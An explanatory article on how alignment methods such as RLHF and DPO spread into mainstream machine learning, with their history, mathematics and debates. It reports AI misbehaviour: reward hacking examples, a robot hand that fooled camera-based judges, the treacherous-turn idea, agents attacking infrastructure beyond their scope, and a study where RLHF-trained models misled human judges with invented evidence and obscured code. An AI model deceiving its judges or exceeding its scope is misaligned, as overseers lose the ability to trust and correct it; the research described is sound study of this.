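# Loss of safety motivation when alignment techniques are absorbed into mainstream machine learning

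## What it means for a method to lose its safety motivation

Since the mid-2010s, researchers worried that advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm have developed or promoted machine learning methods to help reduce that risk. Several of these methods are now ordinary tools. Companies use them to build products and university groups use them to raise test scores, often without mentioning the danger that originally motivated work on them.

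Training on human preferences is the best-known case. A person picks the better of two model outputs, and after many such choices the software adjusts the model to produce more of what people pick. The most common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One team can use this method to study whether people can supervise a system smarter than they are, while another can run the same code to make a chatbot's answers more pleasant.

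The first team is working on alignment in the original sense, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Absorption happens when researchers or companies adopt a method that another group developed for safety reasons. People disagree about whether absorption strips a method of its purpose, partly because they treat three separate things as one.

### Method, question and vocabulary

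A method, the safety question that motivated it, and the vocabulary that developed around both can each spread without the other two. The method is a procedure that a programmer can copy. The safety question is the specific concern about harm from capable AI that the method's developers hoped it would help address. The vocabulary includes terms such as "alignment", "oversight" and "reward hacking".

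The word "alignment" is now used both for improving a chatbot's manners and for preventing AI agents from breaking into computer systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) borrows the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five things an AI system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Großmann observes that researchers increasingly treat this broad goal as a practical engineering problem, which they approach with RLHF or with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. The older, safety-related meaning is also still in use. Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR, which used the term "misalignment incident" for a case in which AI agents kept attacking outside infrastructure after one of them had written that the exploit was outside its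 intended scope.

People who care about harm also disagree about what "alignment" means. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety researchers who treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers who treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the objective represents.

Researchers may also keep working on a safety question after they stop using its original terms. For example, a researcher who privately worries about human extinction may present a result as an improvement to self-driving cars, and a search for the word "extinction" will miss it.

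### How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated the worry

Early writing on the dangers of advanced AI came largely from outside machine learning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about what machines far more intelligent than people might do with a badly chosen goal. Roytburg and Miller credit one paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with turning these concerns into a technical research agenda. In it, Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley discussed "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

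| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the environment | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole, so a high score can defeat its purpose | Disable its own vision and so find no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The right objective costs too much to check often | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
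| Safe exploration | The system has to try things in order to learn | Push a wet mop into an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Clean an office with chemicals meant for a factory floor |

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had discussed a version of the side effects problem informally, under the heading of "low impact agents", before Amodei and colleagues turned it into a penalty that a programmer could write down. The simplest penalty is a distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. They point out that this fails because the robot would resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better penalty compares what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing, so the robot is not penalised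 for changes that were coming anyway. But it is hard to define "doing nothing" for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. A graduate student could start working on that problem immediately without having any opinion about superintelligence.

That was roughly the intention. The paper argues that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which invite imprecise speculation. It separates its own empirical work from that of a "Futurist Community", in which it places Armstrong's institute. The post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), called the five problems minor for now but important for future systems.

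Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had not been happy with how the safety community phrased things, because it spoke abstractly about utility functions and offered little that anyone could act on. Machine learning researchers largely took AI safety to mean a fear of malevolent machines. Nobody could experiment on an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) because nobody could build one yet. Amodei proposed a "short term bridge", which meant finding a conceptually similar problem that researchers could test now. For distributional shift, his example was a photo-captioning system that had been trained on too few photos of dark-skinned people and labelled a Black person a gorilla, which he compared to an AGI that had trained in a simulation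 and then met the real world.

The authors had not given up the larger worry. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, Amodei said that some of Bostrom's scenarios arise from the same problems in a system more powerful than humans. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to readers of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as a guide to how tractable the risks from advanced AI might be, and mentioned that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. The paper alone gives a much weaker impression of this concern.

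The framing won over people whom the older arguments had not. Amodei told Conn's listeners that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and outspoken sceptic about long-term AI risk, had praised the authors for asking the right questions. It also made the larger worry easy to leave behind, and this showed early. When Amodei and others published their first experiment on learning from human preferences in 2017, some colleagues at OpenAI saw at once what he meant by safety work. Others, he told Wiblin, answered that it was just machine learning and that they did not see the connection to AGI. These were people at a laboratory where, by his account, most staff thought safety worth considering. His plan was to write another paper that drew the connection again. (*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a 2024 reassessment, raised a different complaint. It held three of the five problems up against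 real cases and looked for aspects of the harm that the framing does not adequately address.)

### Why many practitioners had ignored the earlier framing

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) give a practitioners' account. If the alignment problem is as intractable as its literature suggests, they ask, "why aren't we scared?" They answer that people who build AI either have not heard of the problem or do not seem to care.

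One is timing. The problem supposes an advanced machine intelligence whose arrival nobody can predict, so discussion of it seems premature.

The other complaint is logical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a catastrophe "strategic" if the system changes the world in the course of maximising its reward, and "agnostic" if the damage is a later, unplanned consequence of using the system. As examples of the second kind, Netflix's recommendation software learned what viewers liked, which led to binge viewing, and cars burn fuel, which warms the climate. They argue that the alignment literature lumps the two kinds together, and that such a definition would make every technology unsafe, and even cows. A definition that broad gives engineers no practical guidance.

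They thought the usual statement of the problem useless, but they still took the danger seriously. In their example, a company puts millions of self-driving cars on the road and lets them keep learning from the reward $R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c$. The safety term $R_s$ penalises accidents, the usefulness term $R_u$ penalises driving below the legal speed, and the comfort term $R_c$ penalises jerky motion. One day all the cars stop and the passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive off along the highway, smoothly and at exactly the legal speed, because the reward has no term for carrying people. This is reward hacking under another name. They also proved that, under their definition, a system that learns only from a fixed dataset is never strategic, because its predictions do not change the data during training.

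This description of the profession is an informed opinion and isn't based on a survey. But it appeared almost four years after *Concrete Problems*, which suggests that the paper had by then influenced only part of the field.

### Three tests, and how each can mislead

Nobody can read a motive off a piece of code, so the evidence has to come from around it.

A paper's stated purpose is the easiest evidence of its motivation to collect. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used it to select 383 papers for a review of the field, excluding any whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. But authors may state a purpose only out of convention. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), a thesis that examines how machine learning research is justified in papers, found that papers which mention real-world applications mostly do so in the introduction and rarely return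 to them. The thesis studied claims of usefulness, not safety, but a sentence about catastrophic risk is as easy to write as one about object detection. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a similar finding that the "broader impact" statements now common in conference papers are often vague about possible harm.

Conversely, a paper may be motivated by safety without mentioning it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, even though their list of agendas included *Concrete Problems*. Part of their explanation was that most work relevant to human survival also bears on smaller problems, and researchers prefer to explain the work through these because they are concrete. In addition, *Dead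 Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that readers are likely to assume a social benefit even when a paper claims none. Anyone who classifies papers by title and abstract alone, as Silva (2026) does in *Whose Safety?*, runs into both difficulties.

A better test is whether adopters keep the design feature that mattered for safety. *Concrete Problems*, for example, considers a model that trains on data from one distribution, $p_0$, and then meets data from another, $p^*$. The paper asks that the model often perform well on $p^*$, and that it detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. An adopter who pursues accuracy and neglects the detection keeps the name of the problem and much of its mathematics, but loses the feature that would stop the paper's cleaning robot from washing office pets with soap.

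This test takes judgement, because someone has to decide which feature mattered, and adopters may keep that feature for reasons other than safety. Amodei told Conn's listeners that a robot that asks its owner about every object would be impractical to sell. Learning from a few human answers therefore had commercial as well as safety value from the start, and a company that still works on it may be doing so only to save money.

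The remaining test is what people measure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts two standards of evidence. Mainstream work shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, while a safety claim has to show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it, and put a bound on the worst case. A score of 99.9% is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the other 0.1% is what matters. If adopters of a safety method report only a higher average on a test of general abilities, they have measured capabilities and added no evidence for the safety claim.

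Safety researchers, however, often fall short of this standard themselves. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found worst-case or adversarial results in four, and independent verification of the central claim in none. Ten papers coded by one person give only an indication, but they are enough to show that a weak evaluation does not by itself distinguish researchers who have stopped asking the safety question from those who still ask it but have not found a way to measure the answer.

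### Four outcomes

Taken together, the tests can support four different verdicts on a group that adopts a method:

- The question is kept if the adopters still ask it in a form its originators would recognise, and look for evidence that bears on it.
- It is narrowed if they ask only part of it, for instance the part that causes trouble in present-day products.
- It is dropped if people who once asked it go on using the method and stop asking.
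- It was never held if the adopters came to the method with a purpose of their own.

Different groups can receive different verdicts for the same method in the same year. "Dropped" is the hardest verdict to establish because it requires evidence that the group once asked the question and evidence from a later date that it had stopped.

Much of the work probably never had a safety motivation. Research on learning what people want from their behaviour predates alignment. *Concrete Problems* cites work from 2005 on apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. It also acknowledges a sizeable earlier literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, some of it from econometrics, and says that less existed on reward hacking and side effects. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh trace robustness research to reliability engineering, and safe reinforcement learning to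 control theory. The largest group of papers in their review deals with noise and outliers in data. Roytburg and Miller describe a line of ethics research that analyses models to help automated decisions make sense to the people they affect, which is a different purpose from catching a deceptive machine. Critch and Krueger's twenty-nine research directions for reducing existential risk include preference learning and transparency, and they expected many of these directions to attract researchers for reasons entirely unrelated to that risk.

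A safety question can become marginal in a field even though nobody there has changed their mind. If a hundred newcomers adopt a method for other purposes while the ten people who developed it continue as before, the share of work that addresses the question falls sharply, even though the amount stays the same. Amodei told Conn's listeners that he had no great objection to a large fraction of the field ignoring social impacts to build, say, a better speech recogniser. He was concerned about whether enough people were left working on the problem, and in 2016 he thought that there had been too few until recently.

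## Learning from human preferences: from alignment experiment to chatbot training

In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published the experiment that some of Dario Amodei's colleagues took for ordinary machine learning. The team trained software to play video games and move simulated robots without showing it the score. The software learned instead from people who watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using later versions of this procedure to train chatbots. Paul Christiano, the first author, had intended the experiment as the easy part of a longer programme, in which the hard part was supervising an AI system when people cannot tell whether its work is good.

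### How the 2017 method works

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, meaning software that acts in some environment, by giving it numerical rewards. A video game supplies the numbers itself. But nobody knows how to write a formula that takes a robot's sensor readings and returns a high number when the robot has scrambled an egg properly, and a rough formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, connected this difficulty to the concern of Bostrom and others that AI systems may have objectives that conflict with human values. They proposed to learn the reward from people. Three processes run at the same time:

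1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. The software takes pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices that people have made so far.

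The reward model assigns a number $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ to each moment $t$ of a clip, based on what the agent observed ($o_t$) and what it did ($a_t$). To turn these numbers into a prediction about a human choice, the team used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

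$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. If the first clip is ahead by 1, it predicts that people will choose that clip 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by 3, 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training pushes the network to give a high probability to the choices people made. Researchers kept using the formula after the experiment, and even DPO, which has no separate reward model, starts from it.

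On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human choices did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 choices, the agent improved a good deal on most of them, but it never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game confuse people. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because the human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

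The team also taught behaviours that had no reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 human choices, collected in less than an hour. The method was cheap because people judged under 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari game cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

In one test, a program replaced the human judges and chose whichever clip had the higher true score. When the team collected all of these choices at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely.

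Much of the approach was old. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its basic method as the same one used by Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had learned rewards from human comparisons in 2012 and 2014, and it lists about a dozen other earlier studies. Those systems handled small problems, often with features that a programmer had chosen by hand. The 2017 paper made the method work with large neural networks at an affordable price. So researchers could, and some surely did, come to preference learning through a line of work that had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

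### The problem that RLHF was supposed to expose

Christiano explained his reasons in 2023. Since about 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train it to produce actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, perhaps fatal ones. People find consequences hard to evaluate. A system might also make what alignment researchers call a treacherous turn, behaving well until it can overpower its overseers and then doing damage too fast for anyone to correct.

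He recalled that before 2017, few people got as far as worrying about these difficulties. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more boring reasons. A working system would answer these doubts and let people observe the remaining problems. He had considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make the demonstration more compelling.

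RLHF also supplied components for more ambitious schemes. In one, iterated amplification, people judge difficult work with help from AI systems they have already trained on easier work. Christiano hoped to have a prototype running on language models by about the end of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to move on to debate, a scheme in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

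This is one man's defence of his own work, six years later, so it needs support from documents of the time. The 2017 paper offers only a little. It cites Bostrom, but its stated aims concern tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour, even if they cannot demonstrate it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is better evidence. It sets out a plan for when AI systems take on work that people cannot assess unaided, such as machine code, the design of a corporate network, or the introduction of a new gene into an ecosystem.

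They called their answer recursive reward modelling. First, a person trains agent $A_1$ on a task the person can judge. Then $A_1$ helps the person judge the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which in turn helps with $A_3$. Suppose someone wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the person gets help from agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the person can train an agent to do it by ordinary reward modelling.

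The plan assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Leike and colleagues cautioned against treating the proposal as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, and they left open whether small mistakes by $A_1$ would grow into large mistakes by $A_3$. They also wanted alignment methods to be "economical", so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned systems instead. Commercial adoption was therefore part of the safety plan from early on. But they warned that a method which fails to keep up with more capable agents "can only serve as a stopgap".

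### From copied sentences to ChatGPT

In mid-2017, Christiano and the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford tried the method on language models, but the models were then too weak to justify scaling it up. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator. Human judges now chose the best of four pieces of text. 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and judges preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

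The team subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{total} = r - \beta\,(\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for a piece of text. The term in brackets compares how likely the model in training ($p_{\text{new}}$) and the original model ($p_{\text{old}}$) are to write that text in response to the same prompt, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the prose coherent. It also keeps the model close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful, which limits a problem known as over-optimization.

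Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human choices to train models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The models became what the team called "smart copiers", and on news articles 98% of their sentences came straight from the source. Judges still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers had told the judges to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and copying is quick to check. The team concluded that the judges had not been measuring the quality the researchers cared about. This was a harmless version of the difficulty that interested Christiano, and it appeared in his group's first published text experiment.

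The next project fixed this problem by supervising the judges more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often each one agreed with the researchers. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons, and judges preferred the summaries of a model trained using them to human-written ones 61% of the time. That model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Greater length explained some, but not most, of the improvement.

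This paper credits earlier research on ranking, which others had applied to search engines, as a source for its reward model. It says the work was motivated by "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". It argues that an invented fact in a summary of a Reddit post is easy to spot, but that mistakes will probably become subtler and more dangerous as AI systems take on more important tasks.

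The paper credits OpenAI's "Reflection team", which Christiano led. By his account, the method now looked ready for production, and the group split its work. Ryan Lowe came to lead those applying it to OpenAI's products, who became a separate team. Others began to study tasks in which human judges need AI systems to solve parts of the problem for them. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over the research team.

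The production work led to InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to do what a user had asked. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked alternative responses, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 further. Judges preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples.

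InstructGPT's results on measures of harm were mixed. When it had to answer from a given text, it invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no improvement on two tests of bias. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, and about the same amount when the prompt did not. When asked for toxic text, it wrote much more than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

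Ouyang and colleagues admitted that their work on current models was "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They argued that it still helped with those problems, because it gave quick feedback about what works and because RLHF is a building block in several proposals for supervising such systems. On the title page, they describe InstructGPT as a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as leads, so research and production were not cleanly separated. They aligned the model with the preferences of some contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and with the instructions that OpenAI had written for them. They did not claim to have aligned it with human values. They added that a paying customer might want a model that keeps people on a website for as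 long as possible, which those people might not want.

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying developers. It said in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. OpenAI described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing and data needed for its original training. According to a footnote, the versions customers received were trained on the same human feedback data but with a slightly different method.

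OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It used the same method as for InstructGPT, with new conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. OpenAI's list of the chatbot's known faults included plausible but wrong answers, which it said were hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to train against. It also attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. The problem of human judges rewarding appearances was now listed as a defect of a consumer product, alongside the chatbot's sensitivity to small changes in wording.

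Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman had built ChatGPT. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he would have known why safety researchers wanted the technique. It is also hard to say that the safety question had been dropped. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, described Schulman as motivated by safety, while Christiano described him as wanting to make useful things, and both may be right.

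### The dispute over acceleration

Habryka thought the whole effort had probably backfired. In a public exchange with Christiano, he estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also did not accept that someone else would soon have done the same. He argued that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the only other laboratory to set up an RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He added that he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and that they had disagreed.

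Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that was easy for anyone to use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out, and that a chatbot trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He compared two successive OpenAI models, the first tuned by imitation and the second by RLHF, and thought the difference was real but modest. He also argued that RLHF was certain to come sooner or later because companies would need it.

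The InstructGPT results don't settle this, but they favour Habryka a little. Judges preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a version of GPT-3 that had only imitated the contractors' examples, a wider margin than Christiano's remark that imitation works "nearly as well" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size. However, preference rates do not measure what customers would pay for or what investors would notice.

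Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies, as a natural experiment. It seemed to have been built without RLHF, and he considered it commercially unviable. The evidence about its training was another commentator's guess, and someone else replied that Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than their first exchange suggested. Habryka put total spending on AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Christiano guessed that without it, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building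 general AI than most investment does. He worried even more about the number of companies that had now joined the race.

Christiano's best-known figure, an acceleration of perhaps a few days, is a separate "wild" guess about the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language-model training as well as RLHF. None of these numbers was measured. Christiano also doubted that safety researchers should try to slow AI by leaving it less useful, because he expected that people would then underestimate it for longer and that progress would come more abruptly afterwards.

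The objection he found most compelling was that his group could perhaps have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something else. He had planned for RLHF to lead to amplification and debate, but most of that follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the ones needed.

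He still thought the work had been worth doing, but he did not think so of all RLHF work. He wrote that readers should reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and that a researcher who improves RLHF needs an argument that the improvement addresses an important failure. One of his examples of work that would qualify was training AI systems to give more correct answers where human overseers cannot easily judge the results.

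### Research on judges who can be fooled

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classed the method's known problems as tractable if better RLHF could deal with them, and fundamental if a full solution would require something other than RLHF. All but three of the 32 authors gave a university as their affiliation, so by then interest in the method's limitations extended well beyond the companies that had popularised it.

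Casper and colleagues classed careless or unrepresentative judges as a tractable problem, along with judges who see too little. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Casper and colleagues considered it a fundamental problem that people cannot evaluate difficult work well and that a model can be rewarded for misleading them. They cited a study in which judges with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They also asked researchers to examine how RLHF as an alignment strategy relates to RLHF as an engineering tool, a distinction that companies had little reason to draw.

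The claim about misleading people was mostly theoretical until *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested it on human judges. In earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers had usually induced the behaviour on purpose, for instance by telling the model to deceive. This team, which included researchers at Anthropic, instead trained models with common RLHF practices on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

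For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on which of two chatbots answered better. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

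They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
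|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The judges' explanations suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, a model that argued for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently, and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and many wrong programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The version from before RLHF had passed 58%, but was clear enough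 for a judge to find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The judges spent at least as much time on outputs produced after RLHF as on those produced before it. When the team trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. The time limit is a more serious objection, because nobody can carefully read passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in three minutes. The experiment therefore shows what happens when judges are rushed, but not how easily patient experts would be fooled. However, the team pointed out that companies often train and advertise their models using votes from anonymous users, who may spend a minute on each. The models in the experiment were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

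The team also tried to catch the errors by looking inside the models. Anthropic researchers had earlier built a probe, a simple detector that reads a network's internal activity. It recognised flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write such code on cue, but a similar probe did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. Developers usually notice a flawed reward by reading a few outputs, but here that check depends on the same human judgement that the model has learned to satisfy.

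## Preference optimization as a general training method

RLHF is awkward to run. A developer has to train a reward model, keep it in memory alongside the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original, and keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published a simpler method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The method, DPO, solves the same mathematical problem without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

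Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when a few teams found that it worked well with unusually small training steps. Nathan Lambert is a researcher who helped build several of these models, and his textbook is partly a first-hand account. Zephyr-Beta, a small open chatbot, came out in October 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 later used DPO or a variant of it. By his account, anyone releasing a good model since late 2023 has had to do some kind of preference tuning.

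### How DPO removes the reward model

Take a single prompt. Write $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ for the probability that the model in training answers it with $y$, and $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ for the same probability under the reference model, the frozen copy. RLHF looks for the model that achieves

$$\max_{p_{\text{new}}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} \right]$$

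Here $r$ is the reward, and the second term is the penalty that Ziegler and colleagues had used on GPT-2.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

$$p_{\text{best}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the reference model is split evenly between two possible answers and the first answer's reward is one point higher, the best model gives the first answer 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is weaker and the figure rises to 88%.

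The solution is no use directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every answer that the model could possibly write. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{best}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry formula, which Christiano and colleagues had used for pairs of video clips, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both and cancels. That leaves a quantity that a computer can calculate from the two models' probabilities. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the formula, which means making this loss small:

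$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_c)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_r)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_r)} \right)$$

The chosen answer is $y_c$, the rejected one is $y_r$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$, training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen answer to $+2$, making the model about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write it. Training has also lowered the log-ratio of the rejected answer to $-1$, making the model about 0.37 times as likely as the reference model to write that one. The margin is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.554. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has improved on this pair.

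Swapping the labels changes the margin to $-0.3$, raises the loss to about 0.854, and makes training push the model towards the answer it had been learning to avoid. The formula has no term for who judged the pair or on what grounds, so the chosen answer may be the one that a careful expert found more honest or the one that a hurried user found more flattering.

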